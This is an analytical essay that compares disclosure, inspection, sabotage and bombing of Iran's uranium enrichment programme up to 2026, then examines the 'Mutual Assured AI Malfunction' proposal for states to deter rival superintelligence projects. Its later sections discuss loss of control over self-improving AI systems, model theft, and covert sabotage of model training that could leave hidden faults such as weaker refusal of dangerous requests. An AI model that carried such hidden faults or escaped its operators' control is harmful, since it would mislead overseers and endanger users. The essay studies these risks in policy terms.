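Between 2002 and 2026, outsiders exposed Iran's uranium enrichment programme, inspected it, sabotaged it, negotiated limits on it and bombed it. This allows a comparison of disclosure and sabotage within a single programme, although sanctions and threats of war accompanied both. Iran has always said the programme is peaceful.

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran enriches its uranium with centrifuges, one of the two methods Iraq had tried. Most of the work goes into the early stages. Uranium enriched to 3.5% has already had about 70% of the work it needs to reach weapons grade, uranium at 20% has had over 90%, and uranium at 60% has had about 99%.

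The table follows the programme on four measures, mostly using the IAEA's quarterly reports.

| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Highest level | Enriched uranium | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | None at Natanz | none | None declared | First visit to Natanz |
| 2004, during the suspension | None | none | Almost none | Declared sites and some others |
| November 2009 | about 3,900 | under 5% | 1,763 kg | Declared sites |
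| November 2010 | about 4,800 | 20% | 3,183 kg | Declared sites |
| Early 2013 | over 9,000 | 20% | 8,271 kg | Declared sites |
| 2016, under the agreement | 5,060 | 3.67% | 300 kg at most | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops, uranium mines |
| Early April 2021 | about 7,000 | 20% | about 3,000 kg | Declared sites, but not workshops |
| June 2025 | over 10,000 | 60% | about 9,040 kg | Declared sites almost daily, but not workshops |
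| November 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | One power plant |

Weights up to 2016 are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the centrifuges. About two-thirds of the gas's weight is uranium. Later weights count only the uranium. The totals up to 2013 include material that Iran had already enriched further.

### The exposure of Natanz

On 14 August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group thought Natanz was a reactor fuel plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, run by the former inspector David Albright, used satellite photographs to identify it as an enrichment plant. American intelligence had apparently been watching the site already, so the announcement revealed more to the public than to governments. But governments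 can keep such information secret for years, and the public accusation made it much harder for Iran to put off a visit by the IAEA.

Inspectors who visited Natanz in February 2003 found a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges and underground halls meant for about 50,000. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz quietly was not itself a violation. But the inspectors also found uranium imports and experiments that Iran should have reported, and the IAEA's board gave it until the end of October to account for them. On 21 October, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections.

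The suspension delayed Iran by less than its full length. The two sides disagreed about what it covered and had to negotiate a second agreement in November 2004. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had used the talks to install equipment at Isfahan, where it turns uranium ore into gas for the centrifuges. In 2005 the Europeans asked Iran to give up enrichment permanently, and Iranians elected a president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was much less willing to compromise. Iran restarted enrichment at Natanz early in 2006. After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council that February, Iran also stopped applying the stricter inspection rules. The exposure had helped keep Natanz idle for more than two years, but Iran would have needed some of that time anyway to finish the plant at Isfahan.

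### Why the weapons work stopped

Iran had also worked on designing a warhead. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted this work in the autumn of 2003. They thought it stopped mainly because exposure of its hidden activities had brought international scrutiny and pressure. If they were right, disclosure stopped the most dangerous part of the programme without destroying anything.

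The rival explanation is the American invasion of Iraq. In spring 2003 the United States took three weeks to defeat an army that Iran had failed to defeat in eight years, and it justified the war by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Iran's leaders could reasonably fear that they were next. The invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, who was probably one of the main reasons Iran had wanted a bomb.

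The timing of Iran's halt fits the inspections slightly better than the invasion of Iraq. The halt coincided with the IAEA's deadline and came about six months after the fall of Baghdad, when American troops were already struggling with an insurgency. Fear of invasion alone also doesn't explain why Iran stopped the work it was hiding but only suspended enrichment, which inspectors had already seen. But the inspectors couldn't use force, and Iran might have defied them if the United States had not just invaded its neighbour, so the exposure would probably have had less effect without the invasion.

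It is also uncertain how much of the work stopped. Files that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest that officials meant to continue parts of it in smaller, better-disguised projects. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that some activities had continued after 2003, though not as a coordinated effort. So the exposure seems to have ended the organised programme but driven some of the remaining work further into hiding.

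The 2007 estimate was itself a disclosure, because the government published its main findings. President George W. Bush complained in his memoirs that it had made a military strike very hard to justify. The good news about Iran reduced the pressure for an attack, whereas good news about the Soviet Union during the missile gap had not stopped the American build-up. The estimate also made sanctions harder to negotiate.

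In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered. Iran said it had built the plant there because Natanz was under threat of attack. Inspectors arrived before any centrifuges were installed.

In *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, Albright and Stricker judged that Iran was unlikely to use Natanz to make a bomb in 2011 or 2012, because inspectors would very probably notice missing uranium within two months, long before Iran had enough for a weapon. They worried more about a secret site with better centrifuges.

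### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

The best evidence of the damage came from the IAEA's cameras. Over about six months from late 2009, they recorded workers removing 900 to 1,000 broken centrifuges and bringing in new ones, according to Warrick's *Washington Post* report, *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) puts the peak number installed at 8,692, so Iran lost roughly one in nine. But this type of centrifuge was unreliable, and officials close to the IAEA thought that up to 10% might fail in an ordinary year, or about 430 in six months. If the cameras' count includes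 ordinary failures, the worm may account for only about half of it.

Production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and then stayed steady for many months. Even so, Albright and colleagues found that nearly 1,000 machines in the worst-hit part of the plant were still out of use in August 2010, and that the plant needed more uranium to produce the same output. In mid-November Iran briefly stopped enriching without saying why.

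Estimates of the delay range from five years or more to less than zero. The high figure came from Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials privately estimated 18 months to two years. Dawn quotes a February 2011 finding by Albright's institute that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow the plant's expansion, but did not delay the growth of the stockpile. Albright thought the less visible effects might matter more. Iran had a limited supply of the special metals it needed for centrifuges, and its leaders now knew that an enemy understood their most sensitive plant in detail.

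Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran. She relies on IAEA inventories, which show output at Natanz rising every year, including when the worm supposedly did its damage. As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she adds that the attack made Iran more careful about security, while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left Iran "to progress quietly".

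Rising output doesn't rule out a delay, as Barzashka partly concedes, because output might have risen faster without the worm. A rough calculation suggests the delay was small. About 4,000 centrifuges were enriching at the time, so if the worm kept another 1,000 out of use for a year, Iran lost about three months' production. That is far below the official American estimate, but the calculation leaves out the scarce metals and any time Iran spent cleaning its computers.

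Her claim that the world relaxed is less convincing, because between 2010 and 2012 the United States, the European Union and the Security Council imposed the toughest sanctions Iran had yet faced. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) did publish a complaint about governments' "self-deception" when Iran already had more than 1,900 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%, enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

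Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who has studied the attack, also thinks it caused at best a temporary slowdown. The Cato Institute quotes him alongside figures showing that Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay explains that the worm could do nothing once Iran knew about it, so its designers limited the damage, making the plant less efficient instead of wrecking it. Covert sabotage generally has this problem, since the more damage it does, the sooner the victim looks for a cause.

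The Stuxnet worm spread far beyond Natanz, to tens of thousands of computers on three continents, though it was harmless to most of them. A security company in Belarus identified it in the summer of 2010, and experts in several countries then worked out what it did and published their findings. As Lindsay points out, Iran got their expertise and the software repairs for free.

The discovery also created risks for other countries. Albright warned that Stuxnet was now a model for anyone who wanted to attack industrial plants, and that it would probably provoke retaliation. In August 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. The virus was less like Stuxnet than like one that had struck Iran's own oil industry a few months earlier, so the attack is better evidence of retaliation and imitation in general than of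 Stuxnet serving as a model.

Stuxnet may still have done some good by helping to prevent an Israeli air strike on Natanz. American officials reportedly hoped it would persuade Israel that bombing the site was unnecessary. A strike in 2010 might well have ended the inspections, as the strikes of 2025 did, so preventing one would probably have mattered more than three months of lost production.

### The 2015 agreement

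By 2013 Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges installed, about half of them enriching. That November it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to freeze parts of the programme while they negotiated. Under the full agreement of July 2015, Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kg of it for 15 years. Inspectors could monitor uranium from the mine onward and centrifuges from the workshop onward. The American government estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

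The agreement took about thirteen times as many centrifuges out of use as Stuxnet broke, and Iran removed them itself while inspectors watched. It also made a secret plant harder to supply, which no sabotage at Natanz could do.

In return, however, Iran got relief from sanctions, and critics such as the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected that it could spend the money on missiles and allied militias. Iran also kept the right to enrich and to develop better centrifuges, and the main limits were due to expire after 10 to 15 years. Unlike sabotage, the agreement required Iran's consent and concessions to it, and lasted only as long as both sides wanted it. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for another year and began to exceed them in mid-2019. Counting from the start of the interim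 freeze in January 2014, negotiation held the programme back for about five and a half years.

Sanctions on oil exports and Rouhani's election as president in 2013 probably did the most to bring Iran to an agreement. Sabotage may have added some pressure, but Iran had more centrifuges running when it began to negotiate seriously than before the worm struck.

### Sabotage at Natanz in April 2021

Sabotage became more frequent after the agreement broke down. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. In November, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier weapons work. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections if sanctions remained. Members had been working on the bill before Fakhrizadeh died, but the killing made it very hard for Rouhani's government to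 stop it. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021. Goldston notes that the IAEA has been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February of that year.

On 11 April 2021 a power failure, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit Natanz. The first reports were of no damage, but Iranian officials later admitted that centrifuges had been damaged, according to The Intercept (2021). Albright thought damaging them was the aim, since power alone is easy to restore. JNS, a Jewish news service, reported an estimate that about 5,000 centrifuges had gone offline. Two days after the power failure, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, and it had begun by the end of the week.

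Rouhani called the step an answer to the sabotage, but there is good evidence that the sabotage was at least partly a pretext. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said in February that Iran might go to 60% enrichment. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna five days before the blackout, and higher enrichment gave Iran something to bargain with. A report by JINSA, an American research group that favours close ties with Israel, suggested that Iran also wanted to save face at home after its security services had failed again.

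The sabotage probably still influenced the timing. It had just taken away much of Iran's enrichment capacity, and with it some bargaining power. Enriching a small amount of uranium to 60% was a quick way to regain some of that power with the machines that still worked. Iran didn't return to 20% after repairing the damage. In 2023 it slowed production of 60% uranium during quiet contacts with Washington, then sped up again, which looks more like bargaining than revenge. Without the blackout, Iran might have started enriching to 60% weeks or months later, or not at all if the talks had gone well.

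Either way, the attack gained little. Iran replaced many of its lost machines with better ones, and its stock of the 60% enriched uranium it began making that week had grown to more than 400 kg by June 2025. After another attack in June 2021, on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, Iran refused for months to let the IAEA replace its cameras there. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras, which the IAEA denied. The attacks gave Iran an argument for restricting inspections, though they may not have been its main reason for doing so.

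### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day. The United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and the war ended two days later. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency stopped its verification work because of the attacks. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily until then.

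The strikes did far more damage than any sabotage. They destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. But on the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister had told him that Iran was taking special measures to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved it. The 60% uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the war began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

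Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long this delayed the programme. Trump claimed that the strikes had obliterated it, and the Pentagon later put the delay at about two years. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* quotes Grossi as saying that the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get nuclear weapons but that it could rebuild. Iran Watch, which tracks the programme, calculates that Iran could make the material for a few bombs in less than a month if it has already equipped new secret sites and can recover most of its uranium and some centrifuges. If it can recover little or nothing, it could take several years. Neither estimate includes the time to build a warhead.

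After Stuxnet, inspectors could count the broken centrifuges as workers carried them out, but they cannot count anything at the bombed sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after the war, then agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to let inspections resume. It let them into some undamaged facilities, including the Tehran research reactor, but abandoned the agreement after the UN restored sanctions later that month. By November, the IAEA had inspected none of the seven sites affected by the attacks.

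The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump said the aim was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They hit nuclear sites again, and Iran's retaliation included attacks on data centres. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but American and Iranian forces were still attacking each other in June. That month the IAEA reported that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Since the agency's February report, inspectors had visited only one nuclear site, the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and is an unlikely place for a weapons programme.

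In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching uranium, which may well be true given the damage, but inspectors cannot confirm it. Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Their first visit was due on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

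Before the 2025 war the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian weapons programme. The attackers may have had better information, and Iran had no convincing civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%. But inspectors can no longer reassure Iran's enemies, or be counted on to catch Iran quickly if it now decides to build a bomb. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor also left outsiders less able to monitor the programme it targeted, but Iraq then had far less weapons-usable uranium than Iran had in 2025.

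In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work has made Iran more suspicious. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information and proposed that inspections return gradually. Iran rejects regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" but has not ruled out all cooperation, and it let inspectors into Bushehr again in September.

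## The proposal that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which every AI power can sabotage the others' most dangerous projects, and all of them know it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In Iran, by contrast, a few states attacked the nuclear programme of a country that could not do the same to theirs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time running Scale AI, a company that prepared training data. They published the proposal in March 2025, and the first detailed criticisms appeared within weeks.

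### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

A state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody. If the state keeps control, it may be able to invent weapons faster than its rivals can respond. For example, it might locate their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops their missiles. Either outcome threatens the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project even if they disagree about how likely the state is to lose control.

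Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A state that started one a few months before its rivals might gain a lead that nobody could close.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. As precedents for preventive action, they mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, so these cases are at least as much evidence of restraint as of preventive action.

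"Superintelligence Strategy" also claims that MAIM is already the default, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is expensive. Burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be exposed to insiders and hackers. On this view, states don't need a treaty, only a shared understanding that a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival considers it an unacceptable risk. The most alarmed rival therefore has the final say, so MAIM relies on the unilateralist's curse to provide security.

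Barnett and Scher agree that threats of sabotage may become the default, but say this is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it isn't clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. As a prediction it looks premature. MAIM requires governments to see training an AI model as close to an act of war, but they regard it as a normal activity and would regard firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance". It would be unlikely to do so if it believed this would invite sabotage.

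*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the critics, predicts that attitudes will change once officials understand the technology. It notes that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. It also argues that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them whatever their leaders believe about superintelligence, because that is the agencies' job. This is probably true, but a leader must still be willing to order an attack.

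If MAIM worked, the next project could not overtake a sabotaged one, because every project that came close would have to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts this as an advantage over racing, since a state that deters its rival also has to slow down. But the benefit depends on the symmetry that Barnett and Scher ask for, because if only one side can carry out its threat, that side can keep going.

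### How the standoff is supposed to stay stable

Hendrycks and colleagues see mutual threats of sabotage as the default, but they don't expect this deterrence to stay stable without effort. The Cold War powers realised that missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence, because a state that felt protected might be tempted to strike first, so in 1972 they agreed to limit such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify giant data centres.

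Under the proposal, states would also tell each other in advance which steps they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they have less need for missiles. They would also stop the smuggling of AI chips, because deterrence depends on whoever holds the chips being rational.

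The remaining measures concern transparency. A state needs to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that merely runs chatbots, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives it the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it follows the rules, since a human inspector would inevitably learn secrets. They admit that this idea is speculative. They also suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together.

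The standoff is meant to last for some years rather than decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay the most dangerous projects until states can agree on a treaty they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

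The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power knows that an attack will bring devastating retaliation. But MAIM is supposed to stop an act before it is complete, rather than punish it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who did it and can be confident that its retaliation will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these don't matter for prevention. A state doesn't need to survive a first strike to sabotage a project, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They are right about that, but to stop a project just in time, a state has to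 know a great deal about its enemy's laboratories, none of which it needs to know to threaten retaliation.

In the commentary "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it has little reason not to try. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, similarly argued that the penalty was too small to stop a determined rival.

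Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against such a rival. States can aim it at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, which gives the rival a reason to choose safer ones. Guarding against attack would also take money and time that the rival could have spent on research. If the rival fortified its project anyway and refused to talk, other states would learn that it intended to continue despite the threat.

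### A model in which fear doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether a large enough shared danger could hold back a race by itself. The first version appeared in December 2025. Two players are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the damage to each player from a disaster, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the two players can expect

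leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the disaster too, so D appears in both lines and cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

With π at 50%, I at 10 and D at 100, a player deploys once the prize is worth 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a player who waits can usually expect peace, so the full harm of a disaster counts against striking first. With the original numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 120.

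Fear can even speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. If D is 100, Tan's formula implies that the player would deploy even a system worth nothing, just to keep the rival from going first.

The cancellation depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. Someone therefore always runs the risk, and the players only choose who. If there were only a 50% chance that the rival would go ahead, waiting might avoid the disaster, and the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 70. Tan contrasts the result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's covers the end of a race.

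The players in Tan's model cannot sabotage each other, but a rough version of sabotage isn't hard to add. Suppose each side has a probability q of disabling the other's project just before deployment, after the other side has paid I. D still cancels, and the threshold becomes I/((1 − q)π). If sabotage works 90% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 200. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter by making the prize harder to win, even when the fear of disaster has no effect.

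The same calculation supports RAND's objection. If a state values the prize at 10,000 because it expects the winner to dominate the world, sabotage has to succeed more than 99.8% of the time before an attempt stops being worthwhile. If the attempt costs 1,000 instead of 10, a success rate above 80% is enough. So Hendrycks and Khoja are right that raising the cost of an attempt matters, though it would have to rise a great deal. A state that believed their account of superintelligence would be the hardest to deter, because it would value the prize very highly.

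### Knowing when a rival has crossed the line

Deterrence requires both states to have some idea of what will trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none as obvious as a missile launch. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, the rival has no clear moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the recursion, meaning a large number of AI systems doing research with no human involvement. They add that a line need not be exact, since the United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. The comparison is weaker than they think, because a vague threat can cover a national blackout, which is rare and obvious, but automation of research is a matter of degree and happens inside companies that have ordinary commercial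 reasons to automate.

Jason Ross Arnold develops the point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Outsiders can count chips and data centres fairly well, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. A spy agency could also overestimate a rival's progress. For example, it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that a breakthrough was near.

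False alarms are likely to be common if real bids for dominance are rare. In an invented example, states monitor 1,000 projects, of which 20 (2%) are real bids. Monitoring detects 90% of the real bids and raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless projects. This produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are correct. The table varies these figures.

| What happens | Real bids detected, out of 20 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
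|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| A second, independent check has to agree | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |
| Projects hide, so detection falls to 60% and false alarms rise to 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |

A cautious government would wait for the second check. But the two checks may not be independent, because a chip purchase that looks suspicious to one agency will look suspicious to the other. Waiting also takes time, and a frightened government may think it can't wait. In the basic example, attacking on the first alarm makes sense if a government thinks ignoring a real bid would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A government that equates a rival's success with its own destruction would easily pass that threshold, and nearly three-quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

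Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause conflict, but they blame superintelligence development in general, and they think MAIM's inspections and discussions would reduce the danger. This reply is fair about the inspections, but under MAIM, states would also develop better methods of attack, and a state with an attack ready can act on a false alarm much faster.

### When progress is faster than the response

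A state could have full knowledge of a rival's AI project and still act too late to stop it. Abecassis argued that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. If it turns out to be faster, they would move the threshold for sabotage to an earlier stage of development.

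Drawing the line earlier eases the problem of speed because it gives states more time, but it worsens the problem of observability because dangerous projects look more like ordinary research at earlier stages. False alarms therefore become more likely just as states become readier to attack.

Arnold describes how speed might also lead to a spiral. Each side thinks the other will attack if it suspects its rival is close, so each thinks it had better attack first. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same way.

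Transparency can reassure a leader whose rival is far behind, as in the race model. But Tan argues that a player who sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the earlier example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of it would make both players wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

MAIM is arguably most useful in this late sprint, because a state about to lose could disable the leader's system instead of deploying a dangerous one of its own. Sabotage would still be a hostile act between nuclear powers, but the world might survive it more easily than the deployment of a dangerous system.

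### Protection and hiding

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. Its owner could rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection would take years and put the owner at a disadvantage against less cautious competitors. Rendall and colleagues argue that, in the longer run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so attacks on a few large sites would achieve little.

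Even successful protection against sabotage may not be reassuring, because it would leave states with only the options most likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

To prevent terrorism, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for companies to protect their models from thieves and hostile insiders, but its plan for deterrence requires projects to stay vulnerable to rival states. These aims are partly compatible, because some defences would stop terrorists but not a major intelligence service. However, a company that secured its most dangerous model against both would remove the options that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to try first.

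The threat of sabotage also discourages disclosure, even though it works best when rivals can see each other's projects and know when to attack and when to hold back. Arnold expects projects that fear attack to adopt extreme secrecy, increase counterespionage and perhaps spread false information to look less advanced than they are. Iraq and Iran both responded to attacks by making inspection harder.

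As the last row of the table shows, harmless projects could hide too, since they can't be sure a rival will recognise them as harmless. Secrecy would then no longer be much of a sign that a project is dangerous. Disclosure would also carry a new risk. An engineer who tells a newspaper that her company has started a recursion may hope a regulator will investigate, but a foreign government may read the same story and see a reason to attack. She might sensibly go to a regulator in confidence instead, which would deprive the foreign government of information that MAIM depends on.

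Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will find inspections more attractive than hiding. They might, if they could trust the inspectors not to help choose targets, as Iran accused inspectors of doing. AI inspectors that revealed only whether a project was complying would help, but as Arnold says, they don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Until then, states would rely heavily on spies, who can steal a model as well as monitor it. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes theft of a model among the covert steps on its ladder. Theft would narrow the leader's advantage, but it would also give a second state the dangerous system.

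### Faults the operators don't know about

If someone covertly sabotages an AI model's training, the model may still work well enough for its owners to use it. Sabotage of centrifuges did not carry this risk, because a broken centrifuge stops enriching uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert attacks that leave a finished model with disappointing performance. They see it as an advantage that training results are hard to predict, because the operators may blame a poor result on bad luck. But operators who don't know about an attack won't know to look for other damage. A saboteur who wants to make the model less capable can't easily make sure that nothing else changes. The same interference might make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, or make it behave badly in rare situations that nobody tests. The operators might then release it, use it to help train later models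 or give it control of something important.

This is an inference, and the chance of serious harm would depend on the attack. Operators might well discard a model that performs badly, or find the fault in ordinary testing. Still, a saboteur who fears that a project's owners will lose control of their AI should worry about making it less predictable. The saboteur might be the only person who knows the model is faulty, and could not warn its users without admitting the sabotage.

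Sabotaging military systems carries another danger. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised one of its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. If the compromised system were advising commanders, the state might not discover the damage until the war had begun.

Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early attacks as messages that a rival has gone too far. A rival that thinks its model merely turned out badly won't get the message, and will probably try again. For sabotage to deter, the victim has to suspect it, even if they can't prove who did it.

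### How far an attack might escalate

Wildeford and Delaney think the danger of escalation might keep states from carrying out their threats of sabotage. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China considered attacking an American AI project, it would have to weigh the risk of American domination some years later against the risk of nuclear war that week, and it might prefer to wait. The United States could also encourage China to wait by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its projects and concealing their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed limits.

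Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a threat to the whole balance of power might seem at least as serious.

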